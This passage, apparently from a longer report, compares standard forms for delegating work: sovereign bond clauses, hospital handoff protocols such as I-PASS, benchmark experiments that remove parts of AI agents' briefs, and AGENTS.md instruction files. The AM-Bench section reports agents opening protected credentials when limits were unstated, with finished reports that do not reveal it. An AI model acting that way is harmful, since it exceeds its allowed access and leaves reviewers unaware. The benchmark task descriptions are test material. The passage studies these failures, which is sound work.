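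Gulati and Scott (2013), in *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction*, looked for the explanation inside law firms by interviewing the lawyers who drafted the bonds. They also built a database of sovereign bonds going back to the nineteenth century. They found that in more than 90% of contracts issued after the ruling, the drafters made no attempt to clarify the clause. Most of the lawyers had no coherent account of its origin or meaning. Gulati and Scott tested existing explanations, including the efficiency of a shared standard and economic or psychological barriers to innovation, and concluded that none fitted their findings.

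They put more weight on how large law firms work. These firms earn money from a high volume of deals and invest little in research that they can't bill to a client. A lawyer who uses the same wording as everyone else is unlikely to be blamed if the clause turns out to be bad. Litigators, who would know about an adverse ruling, seldom work on new deals. Revising the clause would also mean an awkward conversation with clients whose existing bonds still contained the risky version. The book's title comes from one lawyer's remark about how little time it took to draft a new contract.

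Kenneth Adams, a consultant on contract drafting, thinks this explanation is too narrow. In his review, *Dysfunction in Contract Drafting* (2014), he objects that one clause in one kind of contract is a slim basis for conclusions about drafting in general. He finds the same muddled language in contracts from company legal departments and from firms of every size, and only 16% of American lawyers in private practice worked at firms with more than 100 lawyers in 2005. He also argues that automated drafting from central templates should make a bad clause easier to fix. He thinks lawyers copy earlier contracts because they lack the time or expertise to reconsider them, and because the profession has no rigorous drafting guidelines and offers little training. He admits that his evidence is mostly anecdotal, and he makes a living teaching people to draft better.

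Adams explains well how obscure wording gets into contracts and stays there unnoticed. He is less convincing about why specialists left this clause unchanged after a ruling that everyone in their field was discussing. The incentives that Gulati and Scott describe seem more relevant here. *Revising Boilerplate* (Choi, Scott and Gulati, 2019), a preliminary study of a different clause, provides some support for their explanation. Lawyers revised that clause more often in deals involving private companies, where conflicts of interest between lawyers and clients are probably smaller.

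### How the wording changed

The same study found that widespread change depends on an industry-wide event that shows lawyers that others are about to revise their clauses too. For pari passu, that event came on 29 August 2014, ten weeks after the Supreme Court declined to hear Argentina's appeal, when the International Capital Market Association, a trade body, published a new standard clause. It also published revised collective action clauses that allow one vote across several bond issues. According to Clifford Chance's *Majority voting for payment term amendments in sovereign loans* (2022), the work took place under the auspices of the US Treasury.

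The new clause, in ICMA's *Standard Pari Passu Provision for the Terms and Conditions of Sovereign Notes* (2014), retains the promise of equal rank but adds that the issuer has "no obligation to effect equal or rateable payment(s) at any time". Any competent lawyer could have written this improved wording in October 2000, but getting the market to adopt it took a shared form and a public signal. Bonds already in circulation when the new clause was published kept their old wording.

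### Copied omissions

The pari passu clause was ambiguous, but templates can also leave out a useful clause entirely. Julian Nyarko studied clauses that require the parties to bring disputes in a particular court or before an arbitrator. Without one, the parties may also fight over where to resolve their dispute. Partners of the phone company Sprint sued it in two states at once under contracts with no such clause for those claims, and Sprint eventually bought eight of the ten partners to end the litigation.

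In *Stickiness and Incomplete Contracts*, Nyarko (2019) used a computer program to search 507,852 contracts that 18,641 companies had filed with the US securities regulator between 2000 and 2016. Only 44% had a clause specifying where disputes should be heard, although 75% specified which law applied. Most companies included the dispute clause in some contracts and omitted it from others, so company policy could not explain the pattern.

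Nyarko then took contracts involving two law firms and compared the opening of each with the firms' earlier work to find out whose template had supplied the first draft. The final contract had a clause on where to sue 87% of the time when that template had one, and 15% of the time when it did not. Whether the other firm usually included such a clause made virtually no difference, which suggests that its lawyers rarely raised the matter. The test covers only contracts where one firm's template was a very close match and the other's was not, so the figures may be less extreme elsewhere.

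Nyarko studied companies that had to find new lawyers after their law firms collapsed. The forced moves changed whether the companies' contracts contained the clause, which suggests that companies don't simply choose law firms whose templates suit them. Partners from the collapsed firms who changed their drafting habits were about as likely to keep their clients as those who didn't. Learning and network benefits don't explain this behaviour well, because nobody can gradually improve a clause that isn't there. Copying without much thought seems more likely.

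The same thing could happen with any widely copied template. A drafting error spreads to every user, and a single bad outcome can then reveal that all of them are exposed, as happened to governments in 2000. Omissions spread just as easily and are harder to spot because there is no odd phrase to notice. People also stop reading text that has caused no trouble. Chowdhury, Chudkowski and Gulati interviewed more than 170 senior lawyers for *The Form Knows Best* and heard that boilerplate dominates contracts and that lawyers rarely consult case law.

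It is reasonable to use a form without reading it if someone competent maintains it. The pari passu clause had no such maintainer until 2014, and its defects could stay hidden for years because they mattered only when a government defaulted. Mistakes in copied instruction files for AI agents may come to light sooner, because an agent acts on old lines that the person who copied them never read.

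## Hospital handoffs: measured effects of a standard brief

Medical researchers have counted errors before and after hospitals adopted a standard form for handoffs, a kind of comparison that construction lacks. In a handoff, a doctor or nurse passes responsibility for a patient to a colleague, often at the end of a shift. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has found that communication errors contribute to about two in three of the most serious incidents.

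### The five parts of I-PASS

I-PASS is a mnemonic for five things a handoff should include. *Tool*, a short guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), lists what belongs under each. In the invented example below, a day doctor hands over a six-year-old patient, Maya, to the night doctor.

| Part | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | Stable, unstable or a "watcher", who might get worse | "Maya is a watcher." |
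| Patient summary | Why the patient is here, treatment so far, current condition | "She came in this morning with a bad asthma attack. She's had steroids and needs her inhaler every two hours. She's breathing room air and still wheezing a little." |
| Action list | Tasks, with times and owners | "Please look up her potassium result at nine and examine her at ten." |
| Situation awareness and contingency planning | What might happen, and what to do if it does | "Last time she got worse fast. If she needs more oxygen, call intensive care." |
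| Synthesis by receiver | The receiver summarizes, asks questions and restates the key actions | "A watcher with asthma. Potassium at nine, examine at ten, and I call intensive care if she needs more than two litres of oxygen. What if the potassium is low?" |

Without the restatement, also called a read-back, neither doctor would have noticed that "more oxygen" was ambiguous. The day doctor meant any oxygen at all and can now correct the misunderstanding. The night doctor's question, which resembles an agent's clarification request, shows that the day doctor gave no plan for a low result.

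Restating a handoff can't catch every mistake. If the day doctor forgot to mention a patient's penicillin allergy, the night doctor could repeat the whole plan correctly and still not know about it. A written handoff with a field for allergies gives the doctors another chance to notice the omission.

### Nine hospitals, before and after

The main evidence for I-PASS comes from *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), a study in the New England Journal of Medicine. The researchers introduced I-PASS on children's wards at nine teaching hospitals in the United States and Canada, none of which had a standard handoff. Each hospital collected data for six months, spent six months introducing I-PASS, and then collected data for another six months, at the same time of year as the first period.

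Research nurses searched medical records, incident reports and daily surveys of the residents, the doctors in specialist training who handed over patients, for errors. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing which period it came from. A preventable adverse event was an error that harmed the patient.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 100 admissions | 24.5 | 18.8 |
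| Preventable adverse events per 100 admissions | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Non-preventable adverse events per 100 admissions | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Minutes of spoken handoff per patient | 2.4 | 2.5 |

Across 10,740 admissions, errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. Diagnostic errors fell by more than a third, but medication errors, which had made up nearly half the total, did not fall significantly. Handoffs took about as long as before, and residents spent no less time with patients.

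Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals. At another, they rose from 22.1 to 26.0 per 100 admissions, possibly by chance. Handoffs improved at all nine, so better communication did not always lead to fewer errors. Two hospitals that started with more than 50 errors per 100 admissions accounted for roughly two-thirds of the overall drop.

The study had no control group, so care might have been improving anyway. This is less likely because the hospitals started at different times and the rate of non-preventable harm, which a better handoff should not affect, hardly changed. But the nurses who collected the incidents knew which period they were in, and the two doctors initially agreed on how to classify an incident only 70% of the time.

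It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the form. Residents had a two-hour workshop, a one-hour role-playing session and a computer module to study. Senior doctors learned to observe handoffs and give feedback, and each hospital ran a campaign with a logo and posters. In *New approach to handoffs slashes errors*, an investigator named Yu says people who first hear of I-PASS tend to think it is just a mnemonic. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which parts of the package mattered most.

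An earlier study by the same team suggests that the exact headings may not matter much. At a single hospital, the team combined training with a different mnemonic, SIGNOUT?, which ended by inviting questions and did not require a restatement. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, AHRQ's review of the evidence on handoffs, reports that errors fell from 33.8 to 18.3 per 100 admissions. This drop was larger than the one I-PASS later achieved, although one hospital is too few for a fair comparison.

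### The larger rollout and the randomized trials

Between 2015 and 2017, the team introduced I-PASS at 32 hospitals, this time including community hospitals and adult wards (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023, *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*). Outside mentors coached each hospital's staff over 18 months, with monthly calls and a site visit. The share of spoken handoffs that usually or always included all five parts rose from 20% to 66%. Observers rated the receiver's synthesis as very good or excellent in 31% of handoffs before the change and 83% afterwards.

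Residents also reported fewer patients harmed by a bad handoff. Minor harms fell from 17.5 to 9.3 per resident per year, and major harms from 1.7 to 0.9, about 47% in each case. This evidence is weaker than the record reviews in the 2014 study because the residents knew about the new method and about four in ten surveys went unanswered. Residents who had spent months learning the method may also have been less inclined to blame a handoff when something went wrong.

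All 32 hospitals applied to take part, so they were probably more committed than most. Several of the researchers hold equity in a company that trains hospitals to use I-PASS. However, Starmer and colleagues report that they designed the study before anyone had thought of the company, and that independent statisticians analysed the data.

Studies by other teams have been less encouraging. AHRQ searched for research up to mid-2024 and found that the evidence of benefit to patients came almost entirely from the developers of I-PASS. Only two of the I-PASS studies were randomized trials, both in intensive care, and neither found a significant effect on patient outcomes. *One chance to get it right* reports that handoffs did improve in one of these trials, in Argentina, where compliance exceeded 70% on every measure without adding time. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After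 Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) found that surgeons were still following the format 18 months later, but readmission rates had not changed significantly.

AHRQ notes that outcomes such as length of stay may be too crude to show the effect of better handoffs, and that some hospitals may have left out parts of the training. It rates the evidence for I-PASS as moderate, up from low, partly because there are good theoretical reasons to expect a benefit and similar methods have worked in aviation. These are sensible reasons to try I-PASS, but they are little evidence of how well it works on a ward.

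A German trial in the same review came closer to testing a form on its own. Doctors on seven intensive care wards received a handoff checklist on a tablet with only brief instructions. During the control periods, the tablet showed a dummy checklist covering matters like vaccination and insurance status, to account for the effect of merely having a checklist. The real checklist did not significantly change deaths, length of stay or readmissions to intensive care, although patients had better organ-function scores in their first 24 hours. The checklist included a read-back, so adding that step to a form may not be enough. But this was a pilot with 1,038 admissions and could easily have missed a modest benefit.

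### The surgical checklist

Surgery offers a clearer contrast between a promising first study and a disappointing rollout. Surgical teams using the World Health Organization's 19-item checklist stop before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. At the second pause, for example, they introduce themselves, confirm the patient's identity and the operation, and check that any necessary antibiotics were given within the past hour.

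I-PASS mainly addresses gaps in instructions, because a night doctor can't follow a contingency plan that nobody mentioned. The surgical checklist deals more with lapses, since surgical teams already know to give antibiotics before the first cut.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested the checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. Local teams introduced it through lectures, written materials or direct guidance, and the lead researchers visited each hospital. Appropriate antibiotic use rose from 56% to 83%. Other health systems quickly adopted the checklist, and Ontario required its hospitals to publish how often they used it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared results for the three months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist.

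| Measure | Eight pilot hospitals | 101 Ontario hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or operations before | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Patients or operations after | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Death rate | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complication rate | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The plausible range for the odds of death ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. This rules out anything like the near-halving in the pilot hospitals, but a modest benefit remains possible. About six in ten of the Ontario operations were day cases, in which deaths are rare with or without a checklist.

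### Why Ontario's results might differ

Ontario's surgical teams may have marked checklist items as done without doing them. Reported compliance never fell below 98% after June 2010. *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, in The Hospitalist, reports that Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health found that figure hard to believe. At a Dutch hospital that made the checklist mandatory, staff fully completed it for only 39% of operations, and the odds of death fell only for those patients. Urbach and colleagues warn that selection probably explains much of this difference. For instance, teams may skip the checklist in an emergency, when the patient is already in greater danger.

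Training is another possible explanation. Ontario did not require team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some special intervention or educational programme. But training doesn't guarantee success. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 checklist studies, includes an American study in which staff received team training, monitoring and coaching. The death rate was 0.9% before and 1.0% after, though infections after colorectal surgery fell by about half.

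The pilot study may also have overstated the checklist's effect. It had no control group, and people often perform better when they know they are being studied (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the operating room did not affect the results, but staff elsewhere in the hospital could still have known about the study. At one hospital, 94% of patients already received all six safety steps that the researchers tracked. That figure did not change, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The new team briefings may have helped, or something unrelated to the checklist may have improved.

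Scotland had more success than Ontario. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* summarizes a study by Ramsay and colleagues of hospital admissions from 2000 to 2014. The study linked the checklist to a 36.6% relative fall in surgical deaths. Non-surgical patients showed no similar improvement, so a general improvement in Scottish hospitals seems unlikely to explain the fall. However, Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme, so it is hard to know how much of the fall the checklist itself caused.

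### Training, restatement and shared wording

This evidence suggests that a standard form can reduce errors when people train to use it and the receiver restates what they have understood. The case for training is stronger because the most impressive results came from programmes that included a lot of it. The case for restatement rests more on reasoning, since none of these studies removed only that step. But it is the only part of I-PASS that lets the person handing over find out what the receiver understood.

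Identical wording across hospitals seems to matter less than a shared form within a ward, because a night doctor who expects a contingency plan will notice when it is missing. The pilot hospitals translated the surgical checklist and adapted it to their routines. In Ontario, 79 hospitals used a Canadian version, four used the WHO's and nine wrote their own, and the results did not vary much between versions.

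Landrigan, one of the I-PASS researchers, hopes the format will become "a common language" for handoffs throughout a hospital. According to *I-PASS reduces harm and improves communication*, introducing it typically takes two or three years, even though it has only five headings.

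## Experiments that remove part of an agent's instructions

The hospital studies could not easily separate the effect of a form from the effect of the training that came with it. Researchers can test the effect of wording more easily with AI agents, because they can clear an agent's memory and repeat the task with one line of the brief changed.

Researchers start with tasks that agents can usually do from complete instructions. They then delete one part of the instructions or make it vaguer, run the agents again, and score the results against the original instructions. If success falls from 80% to 50%, the missing part accounted for 30 percentage points of the success rate for those agents on those tasks. Ji and colleagues do something similar for operations on live systems, while the experiments below cover office work, data processing and programming.

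### Seven versions of 48 tasks

In October 2026, Huang and colleagues published AM-Bench, which adapts 48 tasks from two existing collections, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harness-Bench. The tasks are ordinary computer work, such as setting permissions on a directory, transcribing audio or reporting on a website's access logs. Each task has a complete brief and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. A language model drafted the incomplete briefs and the researchers reviewed them. Five models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and the GLM family then attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses:

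48 tasks × 7 versions × 5 models × 4 harnesses × 3 attempts = 20,160 runs

One task is to count the lines in a file. In the brief with an ambiguous goal, the agent's task is to "pick a suitable summary" of the file. The brief with no goal gives the file's location and some restrictions, but no work to do. In a task about sales figures, the complete brief identifies the authoritative data. The ambiguous brief refers only to "available task sources", and the brief with missing context also omits the tool for submitting the report. A scheduling task tests constraints. Its complete brief forbids the agent to open certain protected files, the ambiguous brief forbids only material that is clearly secret, and the third brief has no such rule.

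Under the strict scoring, an agent that produced the right output file in the directory task but skipped the required validation step did not count as having completed the work. Each row below covers 2,880 runs. The last column is an estimate of what success would have been if someone had answered the agents' questions.

| Brief | Completion | Compliance | Success | Runs with a question | Estimated success with answers |
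|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

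When the brief left out the goal, most agents did no harm but failed to finish the task. When the context was ambiguous, agents searched for information, and their runs used about 69% more tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes, and a rough measure of cost) than runs with a complete brief. The agents probably used some of the extra tokens to compare possible data sources.

When constraints were missing, agents finished as often as they did with a complete brief, but every run that finished broke one of the original limits. Checking the finished work would not necessarily have revealed this. In the twelve runs that Huang and colleagues compared, one model wrote byte-for-byte identical access-log reports, although it had opened secret material during some of them. All twelve reports would have met acceptance criteria that cover only the output, so a reviewer would also need the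 log of what the agent opened.

Vague briefs also made results less repeatable. With a complete brief, a given model and harness succeeded at least once in three attempts on 85% of tasks and all three times on 67%. With an ambiguous goal, these figures fell to 40% and 11%. Someone who gets a good result from a vague brief therefore has little reason to expect another.

### How much the zero means

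The 0% success rate with missing constraints is partly a product of the experiment's design. Huang and colleagues scored every run against the complete brief, so agents lost marks for breaking rules they hadn't been given. The scheduling brief without constraints even told agents to use any validation material "that appears useful". The tool descriptions also differed. With the complete brief, one restricted tool's description included a warning that it exposed protected credentials and wasn't needed. Without the constraints, the same tool was described simply as providing the complete validation packet for the task.

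An agent that opened the packet was following its instructions. The result shows how agents behave when a rule is absent and the remaining text encourages them to break it. If the brief had merely omitted the rule and the tool had kept its warning, compliance would probably have been higher than 4.7%.

This is a gap in the instructions rather than a failure to follow them. Agents given complete briefs broke a stated limit in only 1.3% of runs, which is some encouraging evidence that they follow the limits they are given. But these runs were short, averaging about seven turns, and the tool descriptions repeated the warnings. An agent has more opportunity to lose track of a limit over hours of work.

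Huang and colleagues stopped any run that reached 300 seconds, which happened in 4% to 10% of runs, depending on the version. Leaving those runs out raised the success rates slightly but didn't change the overall pattern. The time limit therefore doesn't explain the results, although it restricts them to tasks an agent can do in five minutes.

### Which gaps prompt a question

Nobody replied to the agents' questions in AM-Bench, so runs that ended with an agent waiting for an answer counted as incomplete. This makes the low completion rate when goals were missing look worse than it is. For one combination of model and harness, the agent had asked for information in about half of the runs that stayed within the limits but didn't finish.

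To estimate what answers would have achieved, Huang and colleagues took each run that included a question and replaced its result with the average for the same task, model and harness under the complete brief. With the goal missing, agents asked in 31.8% of runs. Of those runs, 95.2% had failed, and the matching runs with complete briefs succeeded 80.3% of the time:

0.318 × 0.952 × 0.803 ≈ 0.24

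Answering the agents' questions would therefore have added about 24 percentage points, raising success from 12.5% to nearly 37%. For missing constraints, the same calculation gives a gain of only 3 points, mainly because agents asked questions in 4.9% of runs.

These estimates are too optimistic in assuming that the answer supplies everything missing and that the agent then performs as well as if it had known from the start, and in leaving out any limit the agent broke before asking. On the other hand, agents might have asked more often if someone had obviously been available to reply.

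An agent given only a file's location has no task to carry out, so it naturally asks a question. A brief without constraints can still seem complete, which gives the agent less reason to ask. Clarification requests therefore work fairly well when the goal was forgotten, but they are a poor substitute for writing down constraints.

How often agents asked also depended heavily on the harness. Averaged over the incomplete briefs, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in the NullClaw harness, compared with about 10% in the others. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47% of runs in NullClaw and 3% in OpenClaw. An agent could therefore stop asking about gaps in its briefs when a company changes the harness, even if the model and the briefs stay the same.

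For people with little time to write a brief, Huang and colleagues recommend stating the constraints first, then the result, then the information needed to reach it. That order makes sense given which omissions agents ask about, but the researchers haven't tested whether following it improves results.

### Deleting or blurring a single detail

AM-Bench removes most of a goal or all of the relevant limits. People probably more often omit a single detail, such as a file name or a date range. LHAW (Pu et al., February 2026) studies omissions of this size. It uses tasks from three existing collections: MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates an office; and SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of code repairs.

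A language model first marked the details in each brief that someone could remove. It rated how much damage a wrong value would do and how easily an agent could guess the right one, and combined the ratings:

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

The name of an output file might score high on criticality and low on guessability, which would make it a good candidate for removal. The model could then delete the detail or replace it with vague words or a generic phrase. In one office task, the original brief specifies sky blue spreadsheet headers and gives the exact colour code. Deleting the detail leaves only an instruction to change the background colour. The vague wording is "a specific shade of blue", and the generic wording is "an appropriate color".

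Pu and colleagues then ran agents on each altered brief to test whether the missing detail mattered. They called a gap outcome-critical if every attempt failed, divergent if some attempts succeeded but the results varied, and benign if agents reliably succeeded without the detail. They discarded a brief if every attempt reached the same result and that result satisfied the altered wording, because the deletion had produced a different but valid task. This rule would probably have excluded some of AM-Bench's briefs without constraints.

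Pu and colleagues deleted one or two details from MCP-Atlas tasks and counted a task as a success if at least one of three attempts passed. They repeated the test with a tool that let agents question a simulated user who knew the original brief.

| Model | Complete brief | One detail deleted | One deleted, questions allowed | Two details deleted | Two deleted, questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
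| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 60.5% | 73.7% | 38.7% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 50.0% | 71.1% | 43.5% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 44.7% | 68.4% | 40.3% | 77.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 44.7% | 76.3% | 35.5% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 52.6% | 63.2% | 38.7% | 66.1% |

When allowed to ask questions, four of the five models did better after two deletions than after one. Two gaps may be easier to notice than one, but the two groups contained different tasks and only 100 altered briefs in total, so the difference could also be chance.

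The size of the fall depends on which briefs the researchers selected. They deliberately made half of the MCP-Atlas sample outcome-critical, and a sample with more benign gaps would have shown a smaller fall. The recovery on outcome-critical briefs is more informative. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate on them rose from 14% without questions to 70% with questions.

Questions helped less elsewhere. In the simulated office, average success fell from 66% to 30% and recovered only to 37% with questions. On code repairs, it fell from 91% to 73% and recovered to 79%. Missing details may hurt code repair less because an agent can often find them in the surrounding code. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, asked questions in only 11% of its code-repair runs and still succeeded on 79% of the altered tasks.

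### When vague wording is worse than none

Pu and colleagues also compared the three ways of removing a detail, using Gemini 3 Flash on the office tasks. The model succeeded on 29.6% of briefs with the detail deleted, 27.5% with a generic phrase in its place and 19.2% with vague wording. They suggest that a phrase like "the file" leads an agent to choose a file confidently, whereas an obvious gap may make it notice that something is missing.

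AM-Bench found the reverse. Success was lower when information was missing than when it was ambiguous, whether the information concerned goals, context or constraints. The results may differ because AM-Bench's ambiguous briefs usually keep useful clues, such as where to submit a report, that its briefs with missing information omit. LHAW's vague phrases add almost no information, though they suggest that the writer had something specific in mind.

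If that explanation is right, a template could do harm by making people fill in every field. Someone who doesn't know which data source to use might write "the usual file" under "Context" just to fill the field. An agent might have noticed the gap if the field had been left empty. The evidence comes from a single 2025 model, so it supports no more than letting people leave a field blank or write "not known, ask me".

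### Whether agents notice that something is missing

In *AMBIG-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested separately how well agents notice missing information and how well they use the answers they get. They had a language model shorten 500 reports of real software problems, mostly by removing code snippets and error messages. Another model, which had the full report, played the user.

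Requiring agents to ask questions raised the share of problems they fixed by up to 74% compared with giving them the shortened report alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the rate it achieved with full reports, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. The better agents tended to read the code first and ask only about what they couldn't find there.

Next, the researchers made questions optional and randomly gave each agent a full or shortened report. They used a neutral prompt, which allowed agents to ask if anything was unclear, and a strong one, which described asking as critical to success. In the table, a missed gap is a shortened report that the agent asked nothing about, and a needless question is one asked about a full report.

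| Model | Missed gaps, neutral prompt | Needless questions, neutral prompt | Missed gaps, strong prompt | Needless questions, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |

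Only Claude Sonnet 4 both missed fewer gaps and asked fewer needless questions under the strong prompt. Llama asked about nearly everything, Qwen never asked, and DeepSeek asked less when the prompt encouraged questions more strongly. A line such as "ask if anything is unclear" in a shared template could therefore affect different agents quite differently. However, all six models date from 2024 or 2025, and the researchers checked for questions only in the first three turns.

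In *Ask or Assume?* (2026), Edwards and Schuster assigned one agent to notice gaps and another to write the code. They report that the two agents fixed 69.4% of problems from incomplete reports, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. Both setups used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model.

More recent models still fail to ask most of the questions they need to. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 419 programming requests with known gaps, such as how to handle an unusual input, and a list of the questions a programmer would need to ask. With a simple prompt, GPT-5.5 asked 15% of these questions, Grok 4.5 16% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 32%. Edwards and Schuster's approach raised these figures only to 20%, 24% and 33%. It also lowered the share of GPT-5.5's questions that were on the list, from 59% to 34%.

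These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Noticing that a bug report lacks its error message is easier than listing every unstated detail of a program, and the researchers ran the models at a low reasoning setting. An agent can also fail to ask a necessary question and still guess what the user wanted. But the results don't suggest that newer models have made complete briefs unnecessary.

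The researchers' own method, also called CONTRA, tests whether a question matters before asking it. For each possible question, a model generates two plausible answers and writes three programs for each. It then runs all six programs on the same inputs and normally drops the question unless the two groups produce different results. With this method, the three models asked 37% to 44% of the necessary questions, and about half of the questions they asked were on the list.

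### When a question is worth the interruption

Pu and colleagues list three drawbacks of asking: it interrupts someone, the work may wait for a reply, and too many questions make people lose confidence in the agent. Asking is worthwhile when the expected harm from a wrong guess outweighs these drawbacks.

Suppose the engineer at the ticket company asks an agent for a report on last month's sales and doesn't mention refunds. There is a 30% chance that the agent will treat them wrongly, and redoing the report would take an hour. The expected rework is

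0.30 × 60 minutes = 18 minutes

If answering a question takes five minutes and settles the matter, asking saves 13 minutes on average. It would still be worthwhile if only half of such answers were any use, because the expected saving would be nine minutes before subtracting the five. The break-even point for a reliable answer is

5 ÷ 60 ≈ 8%

so the agent shouldn't ask about a detail, such as the colour of a chart, if it has only a 3% chance of causing the same amount of rework.

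The risk that justifies asking a question is much lower when the damage is hard to undo. If restoring the payments service would take 20 hours, a question that takes five minutes is worth asking once the risk of deleting the service by mistake exceeds about 0.4%.

Agents can take into account how disruptive an interruption would be if someone tells them. In another test on MCP-Atlas, Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was present and waiting to answer questions, or that the user was a busy executive who should be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure. Over 300 runs, the agent asked the attentive user 266 questions and the executive 124. Without questions, it passed 39.3% of the checkpoints in its tasks. Asking the executive questions raised this by 16.7 percentage points, and asking the attentive user raised it by 25.6.

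The executive's answers were therefore more useful per question. It took about two and a half questions to the executive to gain the equivalent of one fully completed run. With the 142 extra questions to the attentive user, the same gain took more than five. At five minutes a question, that is about 27 minutes, which is still worthwhile if the alternative is an afternoon of rework.

The agent has to estimate the 30% risk itself, and can do so only for gaps it has noticed. Suri, Mathur and colleagues, in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, distinguish uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty about the model's own predictions. Asking the user a question mainly helps with the first kind. But an agent with no stated constraints may have neither kind of uncertainty, and would then estimate the risk as near zero when a question would be most useful.

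A brief can get around this problem by telling the agent exactly when to ask. To follow "Stop if more than 20 deployments qualify", the agent only has to count. A read-back of the agent's plan can also catch a gap the agent doesn't suspect, because the engineer would see the payments service on the list of deployments to delete.

### From missing information to better briefs

Removal experiments measure how much a piece of information is worth to an agent that lacks it. They can't show that giving people a template makes them supply that information. The benefit of a heading depends on two further quantities:

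benefit = share of briefs with the gap × share of those gaps the heading gets people to fill × loss from the gap

Suppose 20% of a company's briefs lack a constraint that matters, and a "Constraints" heading leads a quarter of those writers to supply it. If each added constraint recovered the full 76.5 points lost in AM-Bench, average success would rise by less than four points (0.20 × 0.25 × 76.5). The experiments estimate only the loss from omitting information, and the 76.5-point figure is probably too high for ordinary work.

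The gaps are also artificial. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their shortened reports with real ones that human reviewers had judged incomplete, and found that the real ones contained more code, error messages and other concrete detail. LHAW goes further and deliberately removes details that are both important and hard to guess. People leave things out for other reasons, for example because everyone in the office already knows them. Some of those omissions will be harmless, but an agent would have no way of knowing about others, such as the sales team's "demo" deployment.

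These experiments support the value of a brief's content, but they don't test whether it matters that briefs share a format. The complete briefs in AM-Bench work because they contain the necessary facts, and none of the experiments compares facts presented under standard headings with the same facts in an ordinary paragraph.

In a direct test, people would delegate tasks they understand, half of them using a template and half starting from a blank page. Agents would carry out the briefs, and the people who wrote them would judge the results against what they had wanted. A third group that received only a reminder to mention limits would also help, since a single sentence might achieve most of what a full template does.

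## Standing instruction files in code repositories: AGENTS.md

AGENTS.md is the closest thing AI agents have to a standard form. It is a text file that many coding agents read before they start work on a project. Since the start of 2026, several teams have compared how agents work with and without the file. They measured different things, which is the main reason their findings seem to conflict.

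The file sits in a repository, the folder that holds a project's code and the history of its changes. On the official site, AGENTS.md, its maintainers describe it as a README for agents, a README being the introduction that developers write for human readers. It contains context and constraints that apply to every task in the project. The goal comes from elsewhere, usually the user's message or a specification for a single feature. The ticket company's file might look like this:

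```
# AGENTS.md

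## Commands
- Build with `make build`. Plain `go build` leaves out settings we need.
- While working, run only the tests for the file you changed.
  The full set takes 25 minutes.

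## Generated files
- Do not edit `client/generated/`. A program writes those files.
  Change `schemas/api.yaml`, then run `make client`.

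## Deployments
- Never delete the deployment called "demo". The sales team uses it.
```

### Origins and use

OpenAI released the format in August 2025 and handed it to the Agentic AI Foundation that December. The foundation, whose members include Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, is part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. At its launch, the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) reported that more than 60,000 projects used AGENTS.md.

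*The Exponential Rise of Agent Instruction Files* (Sharma, 2026) counted 1.4 million AGENTS.md files on GitHub in late November 2026. Large projects often have one in each subfolder, so only 719,000 repositories had one at the top level. Slightly more repositories had a CLAUDE.md, the equivalent for Anthropic's agent Claude Code. Claude Code has also supported AGENTS.md since September 2026, according to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of 22,854 repositories.

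### How an agent loads the file

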